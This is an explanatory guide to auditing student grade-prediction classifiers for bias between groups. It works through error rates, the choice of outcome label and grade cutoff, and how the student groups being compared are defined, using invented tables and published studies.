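# Auditing grade-prediction classifiers for bias across student groups

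## What grade-prediction classifiers do and what a fairness audit checks

A grade-prediction classifier is a statistical model that uses past students' records to estimate whether a current student will earn a good grade in a course. Schools and universities use these estimates mostly to decide which students to offer help, such as a call from an advisor or a tutoring slot. A fairness audit compares the classifier's predictions and errors across groups of students, such as women and men, or students of different races. The arithmetic is mostly counting and division, but choosing what to count, and for which groups, takes more care.

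### From past records to a prediction

A developer begins with a table of students who have already finished the course. Most of the columns hold features, the facts from which the model makes its prediction: earlier grades, admission test scores, credits taken, sometimes logs of clicks on the course website. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the developer wants to predict. Here the label is an above-average grade, which means a grade at or above the median for that course. (Strictly that is a statement about the median and not the average, but the phrase is shorter.)

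A grade-prediction model can use only features that are available when the prediction is made. Brooks and Thompson, in *Predictive Modelling in Teaching and Learning*, give the example of a midterm exam mark, which may predict the final grade very well but can't go into the model if staff want to step in before the midterm. Some teams therefore build a model for each week of term, each with a little more information than the last.

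A learning algorithm then searches the table for patterns that connect the features to the label. A decision tree, one of the simpler kinds, repeatedly splits the students by testing one feature at a time, such as whether the prior grade average is above 3.2 or whether the student took calculus, until the students in each branch mostly share the same outcome. A random forest grows many such trees, each on a random subsample of the records, and combines their predictions. Other algorithms work differently, but this hardly matters for an audit because most of them can also produce a score, the estimated probability that a student will earn an above-average grade.

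Someone has to set a threshold to turn scores into decisions. A student whose score is at or above the threshold gets a positive prediction, "above average". The system flags all other students, which means it predicts below-average grades for them and may recommend them for support. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.62 gives a positive prediction and a score of 0.41 gives a flag. The usual software default is 0.5, but a college with few advisors might set the threshold much lower to flag only the students at greatest risk.

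A model can also overfit, meaning that it fits quirks of the records used to build it and then predicts far better for those students than for new ones. So developers hold back part of the data as a test set, fit the model to the rest (the training data), and evaluate it only on the test set. An audit should use the test set for the same reason. But results on the test set don't show how well the model will work after a course changes. Brooks and Thompson warn that when a course undergoes a major redesign, say from a single term paper to weekly quizzes, the old records no longer describe the new students' situation, and predictions from term work become unreliable.

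### Who uses the predictions

Colleges most often use grade predictions to make early-warning lists. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an advisor at a public college who opens her dashboard early in the fall term, finds forty flagged students, and spends the next month working through them. The scene is a composite that draws on fieldwork at a college in Ontario. Colleges rarely build these systems themselves. Some buy finished platforms such as EAB Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, and others buy tools such as DataRobot that automate model-building on the college's own data.

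Georgia State University's system monitors hundreds of risk indicators for every undergraduate and generates tens of thousands of alerts a year, which prompt advisors to call, email or text, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*. Austin Community College in Texas began rolling out a new platform to roughly 46,000 students in fall 2026, according to Bay (2026), *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success*. The college's chancellor complained that existing early alerts involve too many steps between the alert and the help.

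Many such systems predict whether a student will drop out or finish a degree, rather than a course grade. They use the same methods, and most of the audit is the same. *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction* (Jiang and Pardos, 2021) lists academic support, curriculum design and course guidance as uses of grade prediction. The stakes are higher in course guidance, where a low prediction could steer a student away from a course instead of towards a tutor.

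Calculated grades have also caused visible harm. After ministers cancelled the summer 2020 exams in England, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical formula to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. The formula lowered 39.1% of grades at A level, the exams that largely decide university entry, according to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020). Four days after results day, the government abandoned the calculated grades, admitting in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that the process had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes".

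### The four outcomes, and the rates that come from them

Once the test set's grades are known, every student falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix. Here is one for 100 invented students.

| | Prediction: above average | Prediction: below average (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade turned out above average | 48 true positives | 12 false negatives | 60 |
| Grade turned out below average | 16 false positives | 24 true negatives | 40 |
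| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The basic rates all come from dividing one of these numbers by another.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all students who actually earn an above-average grade | 60/100 = 60% |
| Positive prediction rate | Share of all students who get a prediction of "above average" | 64/100 = 64% |
| True positive rate (recall) | Among students who earn an above-average grade, the share with a positive prediction | 48/60 = 80% |
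| False positive rate | Among students who end below average, the share with a positive prediction | 16/40 = 40% |
| Precision | Among students with a positive prediction, the share who earn an above-average grade | 48/64 = 75% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are correct | 72/100 = 72% |

People tend to confuse the denominators of the true positive rate and precision. Both metrics have a numerator of 48, but the true positive rate divides it by the number of students who did well, and precision divides it by the number the model predicted would do well.

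Here, "positive" means a prediction of success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the system fails to flag. As McConvey and colleagues describe it, that student never appears on any advisor's list, while a false negative is a successful student who takes up a scarce advising slot. A system that treats "at risk" as its positive class reverses the two terms, so anyone comparing published audits has to check which class each one treats as positive.

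In *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker audited models meant to help university advisors. They argued that flagging a student who doesn't need help brings some extra contact and does little harm, whereas a student the model misses may get no help at all. McConvey and colleagues are more concerned about needless flags. Their imagined advisor's list includes a first-generation student who is managing well and takes the flag as a judgment that she does not belong. Which view fits probably depends on how the college responds to a flag. A friendly email with a tutoring link wastes little if the student ignores it, but a month of an advisor's time is a much larger loss.

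Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. Suppose the college raises the threshold and flags 16 more students, half of whom would have done well anyway. False positives fall from 16 to 8, false negatives rise from 12 to 20, and accuracy stays at 72%. The list grows from 36 students to 52 and now includes 32 of the 40 who end below average, up from 24. Two colleges could therefore use the same model and report the same accuracy but flag quite different numbers of students.

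### What an audit compares

A fairness audit fills in a separate confusion matrix for each group of students, calculates the same rates from each matrix, and compares them between groups. The difference in a rate between two groups is called a gap. If the true positive rate is 80% for one group and 65% for another, the gap is 15 percentage points, and successful students in the second group are needlessly flagged more often.

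The auditor needs only the label, score, prediction and group for each student in the test set. A college can therefore audit a vendor's proprietary product without seeing inside the model, although tracing the cause of a gap is then much harder. The audit requires each student's group even if the model never uses it. Anderson and colleagues left ethnicity and gender out of their models' features but needed both to audit the models.

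Auditing a model is separate from making it fair. Anderson and colleagues describe their own assessments as checks for bias, not ways to prevent it. They found differences generally under five percentage points, but noted that nobody had established how much unfairness is acceptable in a model with real consequences. The institution has to make that judgment, because the rates in the table don't determine it.

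There is also a practical reason to keep the two jobs apart. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, point out that a correction based on a poor estimate of bias can do harm. If a minority group is small, chance alone can make the model look biased against the majority, and correcting for this would introduce real bias against the minority. They also reject the question of whether a model is biased, because they hold that no educational algorithm is entirely free of bias. An audit should report the size of each gap and how uncertain that size is.

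All of this concerns group fairness, which means that some statistical measure is equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Individual fairness requires that similar students receive similar treatment, whatever group they belong to. It is hard to apply because someone has to define "similar" and decide, for example, whether a student with a 3.0 average and a full-time job is similar to one with a 3.0 and no job. Choi and colleagues say this is why most empirical work measures group fairness.

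The UK's 2020 exam grades show that checking a model for bias between groups is different from checking the grades of individual students. All the UK regulators had checked their calculated grades for groups at risk of disadvantage, and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that attainment gaps had not widened. But few people had reviewed individual students' results before results day, and the regulators expected appeals to correct unusual cases. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, also note that the formula gave poorer grades to students in state-funded schools and better grades, sometimes better than their teachers had predicted, to students in smaller independent schools. A model can therefore pass a check that gaps are no wider than in earlier years and still show a disparity when its grades are compared with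 teachers' grades.

### The worked example

In *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, Lee and Kizilcec (2020) built and audited a classifier of this kind. They used one US university's administrative records for six courses required by a single major, from Fall 2014 to Spring 2019. The table has 5,443 rows and 56 columns. The classifier predicts whether a student's grade will be at or above the course median, and it is intended to help teaching and advising staff identify early which students need support.

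The model is a random forest with the software's default settings and a threshold of 0.5. Lee and Kizilcec trained it on the earlier terms, about 78.4% of the data, and tested it on Spring 2019, which leaves fewer than 1,200 rows for the audit. Splitting by date is sensible because a real system makes predictions about next term's students from previous terms, and a random split would have let the model train on classmates of the students in the test set. However, anything peculiar to Spring 2019 ends up in the results.

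The random forest's overall accuracy was 0.73, about six percentage points higher than that of a rule that predicted "above average" for every student and so flagged nobody. That rule would have been right 66.6% of the time, because 66.6% of the labels in the test set were positive. (The share can be well above half because every student who ties at the median counts as above average.) Since the rule would be useless to an advisor, the comparison reveals more about accuracy as a measure than about the model.

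This small study from 2020 covers one major at one university, so its numbers shouldn't be taken as typical of the products colleges buy today. It is a good worked example because Lee and Kizilcec published the figures for each group, so a reader can recalculate every gap by hand. They found gender and racial bias on two of the three fairness measures they considered, then adjusted the model's outputs to see what they would lose by correcting it.

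### The order of the steps

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, sets out four steps in *Performing a Fairness Assessment*: identify the harms, identify the groups that might suffer them, quantify the harms, and compare them across the groups. Auditing a classifier that decides who gets help takes a few more steps, mostly after the comparison. The order matters because each step depends on decisions made in earlier ones.

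1. State what the prediction is for, and check that the label suits that purpose.
2. Define the groups, and count the students in each.
3. Fill in a confusion matrix for each group and calculate the rates and gaps.
4. Decide which gaps matter most. When base rates differ between groups, the rates generally cannot all be equal at once.
5. Compare the scores themselves across all thresholds, since the college may later move the threshold.
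6. Test whether each gap could be chance.
7. Look for the source of any gap that survives, in the data, the label or the model.
8. If the institution adjusts the model, audit the adjusted version again from step 3.
9. Repeat the audit once the system is in use, on the students it is actually flagging.

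## Stating what the prediction is for and which outcome it predicts

An auditor first needs to state what the prediction is for and which outcome it predicts, because the same error can do a student serious harm or almost none, depending on how the college uses the prediction. An auditor who doesn't know how it is used can calculate every rate correctly and still report the wrong gap between groups.

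### One classifier, two uses

Suppose a college has two plans for using the same classifier. In the first, the college invites students with a positive prediction to an honours section. In the second, flagged students get a call from an advisor and an offer of tutoring.

In the honours plan, false negatives do more harm. A student who would have earned an above-average grade is flagged and never hears about the honours section. A false positive puts a student into a class that may be too hard for him, which does some harm, but mostly it uses up a seat and some of the instructor's time. In the support plan, false positives do more harm because nobody calls the struggling student, while a false negative takes up an hour or so of an advisor's time.

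| | Positive prediction opens an honours seat | Flag brings support |
|---|---|---|
| False negative (would do well, but flagged) | Harms the student, who gets no invitation | Wastes advising time and may stigmatise |
| False positive (would do poorly, not flagged) | Wastes a seat and teaching time | Harms the student, who gets no help |
| Rate to compare first | True positive rate | False positive rate |

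Which group is at a disadvantage can depend on which type of error is harmful. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 students, 60 of whom earn above-average grades.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among the 60 who do well | 6 (10%) | 18 (30%) |
| Not flagged, among the 40 who end below average | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |

Under the honours plan, the classifier is unfair to group B, because its strong students miss out on honours three times as often as those in group A. Under the support plan, it is unfair to group A, because half of that group's struggling students get no call.

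Jiang and Pardos found the same pattern in real data from the University of California, Berkeley. Their baseline model predicted whether a student would get an A-range grade. Among students who got one, it wrongly predicted a lower grade for 29.7% of Chicano and Latino students and 19.9% of White students. Among those who didn't, it wrongly predicted an A-range grade for 19.0% of Chicano and Latino students and 29.2% of White students. A campus that used the model to hand out opportunities would be "underplacing" Chicano and Latino students, to use the paper's word. If it used the same model to find students who need tutoring, it would more often overlook White students.

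The worked example does not settle what the prediction is for. Lee and Kizilcec mention that staff might use it to direct support to struggling students or to guide students' course planning. They then adjust their model to equalize true positive rates, which suits course planning better than support. An advisor would first want the false positive rate, which their table omits but a reader can work out from the other figures.

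### Wrong flags and limited advising time

Counting a needless flag as a wasted hour is right only if the flag itself does no harm. According to *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), a paper on AI in student advising, staff who see a risk label may treat the student differently and offer less help, which can cause the poor result the model predicted. If staff at a college react that way, false negatives harm students in the support plan too, and the auditor has to compare both error rates. Who sees the flag probably matters a good deal. An instructor who knows about it while marking the student's essays is a bigger risk than an advisor who sends a private email.

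Advisors may not have time to help every flagged student. McConvey and colleagues treat flag rates of roughly 8–25% as the range that advisors can typically handle. At its threshold of 0.5, the worked example's model flagged 37.6% of men and 24.7% of women, or roughly 300 in every 1,000 students. Suppose that advisors can call 150 of those 300 and start with the lowest scores. The other 150 get no help, just like students with a positive prediction. The audit should therefore count them as not flagged and calculate its rates using the score of the last student advisors can call as the cutoff.

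A fixed number of advising slots also makes needless flags more harmful. When the list has more students than the advisors can see, each student on it who would have succeeded anyway may take a slot from one who is struggling. An auditor who knows the advisors' capacity can quantify this harm, but without that information will tend to underestimate it.

### Where to cut the grades

The intended use should also determine what the classifier predicts. A college that wants to know who needs tutoring has no direct measure of that need, so the developer picks a recorded outcome to stand in for it. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight of them in education, about how they make this choice. The interviewees weighed validity against practical concerns such as simplicity and predictability, and sometimes switched outcomes when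 the first proved too hard to predict. The label in a finished product may be the one that was easiest to predict, so the auditor should ask which outcomes the developers tried before it.

For grades, choosing the outcome to predict mostly means choosing a cutoff grade. In an invented course with 20 students, eight get As, eight get Bs, two get Cs, one gets a D and one gets an F. On the usual four-point scale, the median is a B (3.0) and the mean is 3.05.

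| Cut | Grades that count as success | Students who succeed | Students a perfect classifier would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the median | B or better | 16 | 4 |
| At or above the mean | A only | 8 | 12 |
| Pass mark | D or better | 19 | 1 |
| Fixed grade-point cut of 2.0 | C or better | 18 | 2 |

The mean and the median are 0.05 apart, but eight students with Bs fall between them. The mean is the least stable of the four cuts because one more A or F can move it past the value of a letter grade. The pass mark and the grade-point cut change only when the policy does.

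Low grade cutoffs make more sense for tutoring because they pick out students who are in trouble. But few students fail, so the error rate for a small group may be based on two or three people. A cutoff at the median gives the auditor more students to count but flags some who are doing fine. Jiang and Pardos set the cutoff at the A range because 56.12% of the enrolments in their data had grades there. Under that cutoff, a student with a B+ counts as below average, and it isn't obvious that she needs help. A high cutoff seems about right for choosing students for an honours section.

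Moving the cut also changes the gaps between groups. At Berkeley, 55–65% of letter grades for White, Asian and international students were in the A range, compared with 35–55% for the four underrepresented groups. Among enrolments graded pass or no pass, the shares passing were much closer, at 90–95% and 85–90%. (These are different enrolments, so the comparison is rough.)

In *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used the records of 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools, with final grades out of 20, and moved the cut between pass and fail from 4 to 16. Every fairness measure they tracked changed, but not all in the same direction. As the cut rose, the gap between girls and boys in false positive rates tended to shrink, while the gap in true positive rates tended to grow. Some of the change is probably chance,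 because the test set had only about 195 pupils, of whom about 30 would have failed at the normal pass mark of 10. A developer could still make a model look more or less fair by moving the cut.

### Why "median or above" can mean two-thirds

Students who tie at the median count as above average, and letter grades produce many ties. In the invented course, the eight students with Bs count as above average along with the eight with As, so 80% of the class is above average.

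This is probably why 66.6% of the worked example's test rows are labeled positive, although Lee and Kizilcec don't publish the grade distribution. They also kept pass/fail grades without explaining how they compared a pass with a median letter grade, which could have raised or lowered that percentage.

The share was lower, at 60.6%, in the earlier terms used for training. One possible reason is that grading drifted. The effect of drift depends on how the developer calculates the median. If the developer sets one median for all years, more generous grading raises the share of students above it, which would fit the worked example. If the developer recalculates the median every term, more generous grading can lower the share. Suppose next year's instructor in the invented course is a little more generous and turns three of the eight Bs into As. Now 11 of the 20 students have an A, the median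 moves up to A, and the share above average drops from 80% to 55%. The five students who still get a B for the same work are now labeled "below average".

If most of those five belong to one group, that group's base rate falls, and the error rates calculated from the label also change. An auditor comparing this year with last year would see a new gap and might blame the model, so it helps to tabulate the share of positive labels by term and group before looking at any predictions.

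A change in how schools assess students can also change the gaps an audit finds between groups. When teachers' grades replaced exams in England in 2020, ethnic minority students probably got slightly higher grades in maths and lower grades in English than they would have got from exams, according to Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe (2024). If a classifier were trained on the exam years and audited on 2020 grades, its group gaps would change even though the classifier had not.

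### Outcomes that the label merges or drops

Labels for outcomes over a whole programme often combine different events. The Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied counts students as successful if they finish their programme within the allowed period, and counts withdrawal, academic failure and transfer as non-success. A student who leaves for a better programme elsewhere therefore gets the same label as one who fails every course. The college had run support programmes for years but could not supply records of who had received help. Some students labelled successful may have finished only because an advisor helped them, and a model trained on these labels could learn that similar students succeed without help.

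Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, measured how merging outcomes affects an audit. Their student data had three outcomes (dropout, still enrolled and graduated), and they compared groups defined by gender and international status. With all three outcomes kept separate, the gap between groups in the predictions they received was 48 percentage points. When they merged "still enrolled" with "graduated" and predicted only dropout, the gap fell to 32 points. Part of that drop may be because a measure of the largest difference has more chances to find one among three outcomes than among two. Merging usually hid disparities, but when they predicted "still enrolled" against everything else, the gap in accuracy rose from 24 points to 40.

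Course-grade labels have a different problem, which is that they can leave out students who withdraw. Lee and Kizilcec removed rows with missing grades, courses that the same student took more than once, and any grade that was not a letter or pass/fail. A student who withdrew in the eighth week would most likely be missing from their data. Jiang and Pardos likewise kept only enrolments that lasted until the end of the semester. Yet a support system would score these students in the first week, and some of them need help more than anyone in the test set. If one group withdraws more often than another, the audit leaves out a larger share of that group.

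### Grades as human judgements

All the error rates are calculated as if the recorded grades were correct. Suppose that two groups of 100 students know the material equally well, and 60 in each deserve an above-average grade. Instructors mark the second group more harshly, so only 50 of its members get one. A classifier that predicts every recorded grade correctly will have a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and a precision of 100% in both groups. It will pass every test based on errors, even though ten students in the second group have the wrong label. The only sign of the harsher marking is the difference in base rates, 60% against 50%, which an auditor could easily mistake for a real difference in achievement.

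Those ten students lose their invitations under the honours plan, while under the support plan they get a call they don't need. Generous marking does more harm in the support plan, because students who need help are missed.

Researchers usually look for biased marking by comparing teachers' grades with tests that someone else marked anonymously, and the results are mixed. Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026), in *Discrimination in Grading?*, compared the two for more than 80,000 German school students in each of two subjects, German and maths. Students who were born abroad, or who had a parent born abroad, got lower grades than other students. But the gap in grades was smaller than the gap in anonymous test scores, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in maths. About half of that difference arose because these students were more often in classes or schools with lenient grading.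 German grades also depend partly on speaking up in class, which the tests didn't measure, so part of the rest could reflect a real difference in performance rather than leniency.

Bredtmann and colleagues note, however, that experiments on exam and essay marking typically find discrimination against minority students, as do many studies comparing students with equal test scores. The equal-score comparisons can mislead because a single test score is a noisy measure of what a student knows. Students from a lower-scoring group who reach a given score are a little more likely to have been lucky that day, so a teacher who has watched them all year will grade them slightly lower and look biased. Bredtmann and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhu on US schools that corrected for this noise and found that teachers rated Black students higher than White students with the same test performance.

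In *Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues (2026) compared students just above and just below each grade boundary instead of using test scores. Teachers in their setting had to give each student a grade and rank the students within each grade. Students on either side of a boundary should be nearly alike, but the teachers' decisions favoured female and white students. Students just above a boundary were also significantly more likely to go to university. Small shifts in teachers' decisions at a boundary matter for an audit too, because a median or pass-mark label depends on the same kind of decision.

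Grades can also be biased even when graders don't consider which group a student belongs to. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that work marked later in a sequence gets lower grades. Canvas, the learning management system in the study, lists submissions alphabetically by default, which puts students with surnames late in the alphabet at a disadvantage. Surnames aren't spread evenly across ethnic groups, so marking order alone might produce a small grade gap between those groups.

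An auditor can't assume that the bias in a given college's grades favours one group or another. If a course has a common exam that graders mark without seeing students' names, the auditor can compare the gaps between groups on the exam with the gaps in final grades. Without such an exam, the audit report should say that its error rates measure how well predictions match instructors' grades.

### Decisions to record before seeing any results

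The auditor should write down the main decisions before seeing the results. Otherwise the auditor could, even unintentionally, pick the cut or the error that makes the gap smallest. The EU AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems, a category that includes some uses in education. Providers will have to state their assumptions about what "the data are supposed to measure and represent". Grazioso and colleagues give 2 December 2027 as the date when these duties take effect.

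Before any of these questions, Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) would ask whether the prediction is desirable at all. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, they argue that fairness research tends to skip this question, and also skips whom a system might harm even when it works correctly. A college could decide, for instance, that offering tutoring to everyone in the course would be better, and then it would have no classifier to audit. If the college goes ahead with the classifier but nobody can fill in the first row below, the audit should stop there.

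| Decision to record | What Lee and Kizilcec state for the worked example |
|---|---|
| What happens to a student after each prediction | Two possible uses, support and course planning |
| Which error harms the student under that use | Failing to identify a successful student |
| How many students staff can call or seat | Nothing |
| The label, its cut, and the terms used to calculate the cut | At or above the course median, with no terms given |
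| What happens to pass/fail grades, withdrawals and repeated courses | Pass/fail kept; other non-letter grades and repeated courses removed |
| Share of positive labels in each term and group | 60.6% in training and 66.6% in testing, not listed by group |
| Who gave the grades, and whether any independent measure exists | Nothing |
| How large a gap would lead the college to act | Nothing |

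## Defining the student groups to compare

After settling what the prediction is for, the auditor has to decide which groups of students to compare. Predictions that show no gap between two broad racial groups can still show a gap of 30 percentage points between smaller groups within them.

### Where the categories come from

Most audits start from anti-discrimination law. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on the basis of which law or policy forbids discrimination. The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine, including age, religion and pregnancy. In US education, separate federal laws cover race, colour and national origin; sex; and disability. An auditor can learn from these laws which attributes to consider, but not how to divide them into groups, such as whether to put students of Korean and Filipino descent in one group or two.

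In practice, auditors usually take the groups from the registrar's records. These use the categories on the admissions form, which often follow official reporting rules. US colleges, for instance, report nonresident students to the federal government as a separate category, whatever their race. Reusing these categories saves an auditor a lot of work, but the people who chose them wanted to count enrolments and weren't thinking about prediction errors.

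When defining groups, researchers often copy the categories in earlier papers or simplify them to suit their methods. Abdu (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, summarises a review of 60 papers about race from the early years of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. The papers used 14 schemes for dividing people by race. The most common, in 11 papers, had only two groups, Black and white. Only about a fifth of the papers gave any reason for their scheme, and some of those reasons were technical, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups. Abdu doesn't object to the variety, since different settings may call for different groups. But when a paper gives no reason, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the groups carefully or for convenience. Similarly, *Lost in Translation* (2022) reports that researchers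 who apply machine learning to education rarely explain in their papers how they understand existing inequities.

Very few auditors ask students to describe themselves, which takes the most work.

### Four schemes in use

The grouping schemes below all come from audits of models that predict student performance. The first is from the worked example. The second is from Berkeley, where Jiang and Pardos used the university's own list. The third is from *Inside the Black Box* (2023), an audit of models that predict college success. The last is from Ateneo de Manila University in the Philippines, where researchers used students' course website activity to train a classifier that predicts whether a grade will be above average.

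| Audit | Groups |
|---|---|
| Worked example | URM (American Indian, Black, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Hispanic, Multicultural); non-URM (Asian, White) |
| Berkeley | White; Asian; International; Chicano/Latino; African American; Native American/Alaskan Native; Pacific Islander; Decline to State |
| *Inside the Black Box* | Black; Hispanic; White; Asian |
| Ateneo de Manila | National Capital Region; rest of Luzon; Mindanao; Visayas; abroad |

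"International" describes where a student comes from, not their race. A Nigerian student on a visa presumably counts as International at Berkeley, so the African American figures there describe mostly domestic students. In the worked example, "Multicultural" probably places a student with one Asian and one White parent in the URM group, even though the scheme puts both Asian and White students in the other group.

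The Manila researchers grouped students by region because the students were studying from home during the Covid lockdowns, and internet access differs a great deal across the Philippines. The worked example's scheme would have put nearly all of these students into a single category, Asian. Grouping them by region let the researchers check the difference they had reason to worry about, and they found that the classifier worked about equally well in all five groups.

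### What merging hides

The invented example below uses the worked example's two groups but leaves out the two smallest categories for simplicity. It covers only students who earned an above-average grade, so the last column is the true positive rate.

| Group | Earned an above-average grade | Of these, predicted to | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Hispanic | 100 | 82 | 82% |
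| Multicultural | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| **All URM** | **200** | **160** | **80%** |
| Asian | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| White | 300 | 234 | 78% |
| **All non-URM** | **400** | **320** | **80%** |

The classifier misses 40% of the successful Black students, but an audit of the two merged groups would report a gap of zero. The classifier identifies successful Multicultural students at a high rate, which offsets those misses in the URM total.

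Merging can also create a gap. Suppose another auditor counts Multicultural students as non-URM. The URM rate falls to 75.7% (106 of 140) and the non-URM rate rises to 81.3% (374 of 460), creating a gap of 5.6 points even though no prediction has changed.

Auditors have good reasons to merge groups. A college may have only four American Indian students in the test set, and an error rate for four people is nearly meaningless. Comparing two merged groups can also reveal real problems. *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, a study of models that predict future maths performance, compared White and Asian students with Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Accuracy was similar for both groups, but the models' predictions were substantially more pessimistic for the second. *Inside the Black Box* kept Black and Hispanic students separate and found that, among students who succeeded, the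 models were more likely to have predicted failure for either group than for White and Asian students. Merging the two groups would have hidden little in that case, but an auditor has to check them separately first to know that.

### Missing and undisclosed data

Some students decline to answer a demographic question, some find no option that fits, and others are never asked. The Ontario college records that McConvey and colleagues analysed combine all of these cases for gender. Of 168,550 students, 83,660 are female, 84,736 are male, and the other 154 are labelled "Unknown Gender". That group covers non-binary students, students who chose "Other" or "Prefer not to say", and students with no entry. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes people who refused to answer with people whose data nobody collected.

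Only 42 of the 154 were in the test set. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 finished their programme on time and that the unadjusted classifier wrongly flagged six of those 18. The true positive rate was therefore 66.7%, compared with 93.1% for women and 87.6% for men. The gap is large, but a single different prediction would have moved the group's rate by more than five points.

It's better to keep such a small group separate, give the counts (12 of 18), and say that they are too small to support a firm conclusion. Adding the 42 students to the men would change the men's true positive rate by less than a tenth of a point, and the audit would no longer show the six wrongly flagged students. Dropping the group would also hide them.

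Students with missing demographic data are easier to handle when there are more of them. McConvey and colleagues kept the 3,100 students with no usable age as a separate group, and Berkeley's "Decline to State" category accounts for 5.55% of enrolments. The Manila researchers left 272 students with no recorded location out of their comparison, although they had used those students' records to train the classifier. These students made up under 5% of the total but outnumbered the Mindanao and Visayas groups combined (269).

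Sometimes too much data is missing to audit an attribute. The Ontario college had recorded whether a student was the first in the family to attend college for only 47% of students, so McConvey and colleagues did not audit by first-generation status. Their classifier still used it as a feature. A gap calculated from that 47% would describe only the students with an answer on file, who may differ from the rest. An auditor can partly check for this by comparing the error rates of students who answered yes, students who answered no, and students with a blank entry. If the blank group's error rates are quite different from both of the others, the report probably shouldn't include the gap between the other two without a warning.

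### Crossing race with gender and other attributes

An intersectional group consists of people who share two or more attributes, such as Black women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the idea of intersectionality in 1989, partly by discussing a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The company had hired white women during years when it hired no Black women, so the court saw no sex discrimination. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine their race and sex claims.

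An audit that checks race and then gender can fail in the same way. In this invented example, each cell gives the true positive rate.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| White | 145 of 200 (72.5%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Total | 175 of 250 (70%) | 175 of 250 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The classifier wrongly flags successful students at the same rate across races and across genders, but it wrongly flags 40% of successful Black women and 20% of successful Black men.

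Real data are rarely this neat, but crossing attributes can still change the result of a comparison. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) reports that in COMPAS, a widely used US criminal-justice dataset, prediction errors were larger for the privileged racial group overall but larger for the unprivileged one among men. In education, *Uncovering Intersectional Inequalities in Academic Growth* attributes about a third of the demographic variation in assessment results from 2015 to 2024 to intersections. That study concerns achievement, not prediction errors, but if the base rates of the crossed groups differ that much, their error rates often will too.

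Researchers at Berkeley wrote a step-by-step fairness framework for practitioners and tested it on grade prediction with data from a large public university, crossing race with gender and race with income. They modified an existing fairness measure to better capture disparities among several subgroups at once. The bias-reduction methods they tried improved fairness, particularly for the crossed groups. One method was adversarial learning, which trains a model so that a second model cannot easily work out a student's group from it. They concluded that institutions should make intersections such as race and gender central to their equity goals.

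Groups shrink very quickly when attributes are combined. *Intersectional Divergence* divides a dataset of 20,802 US law students by two sexes and two racial categories, which gives groups of 10,098, 7,396, 1,731 and 1,577. If a fifth of the records are held back for testing, the smallest group has about 315 students in the test set, which is still workable. The worked example's test set has only about 1,180 rows. If 15% of them belong to one racial group, that makes 177 students, of whom perhaps 88 are women. If a quarter of those women are first-generation students, 22 remain. If 13 of the 22 earn above-average grades, the false positive rate depends on the other nine, and changing one of their predictions moves it by 11 percentage points.

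An auditor cannot check every combination of protected characteristics. By one count, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists 17. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 131,072 combinations, more than the number of students at almost any university.

Checking many small groups also makes it more likely that one of them will show a disparity by chance. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) audited two medical prediction models and found larger disparities between crossed groups than between groups defined by race or gender alone. However, most of these disparities were about as large as they would expect if group membership were random. A larger gap in a crossed group may therefore be a real harm that a simpler audit missed, or it may be noise, and the auditor needs tests for chance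 to tell which.

Some critics think comparing crossed groups still misses the point. The philosopher Kong (2022) objects that this approach attends to the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, and neglects the intersection of racism and sexism. Mirsch, Strube and Leicht-Scholten (2025), in *Invisible Inequalities*, want evaluations of educational AI to centre on the experiences of marginalised people. Talking to students could well help a college decide which of the thousands of possible combinations to check, but the college would still need error rates, because interviews won't reveal how often the classifier is wrong.

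### Asking students who they are

In *Constructing categories*, Belitz, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2023) argue that auditors should build some categories from students' own accounts of their identities. They say legally protected categories leave out identities that affect learning. For example, seeing oneself as a "math person" isn't a legally protected category, but it may matter a good deal in a maths course. Broad racial labels also group together students with very different lives, and a label such as "more than one race" groups together an even wider range.

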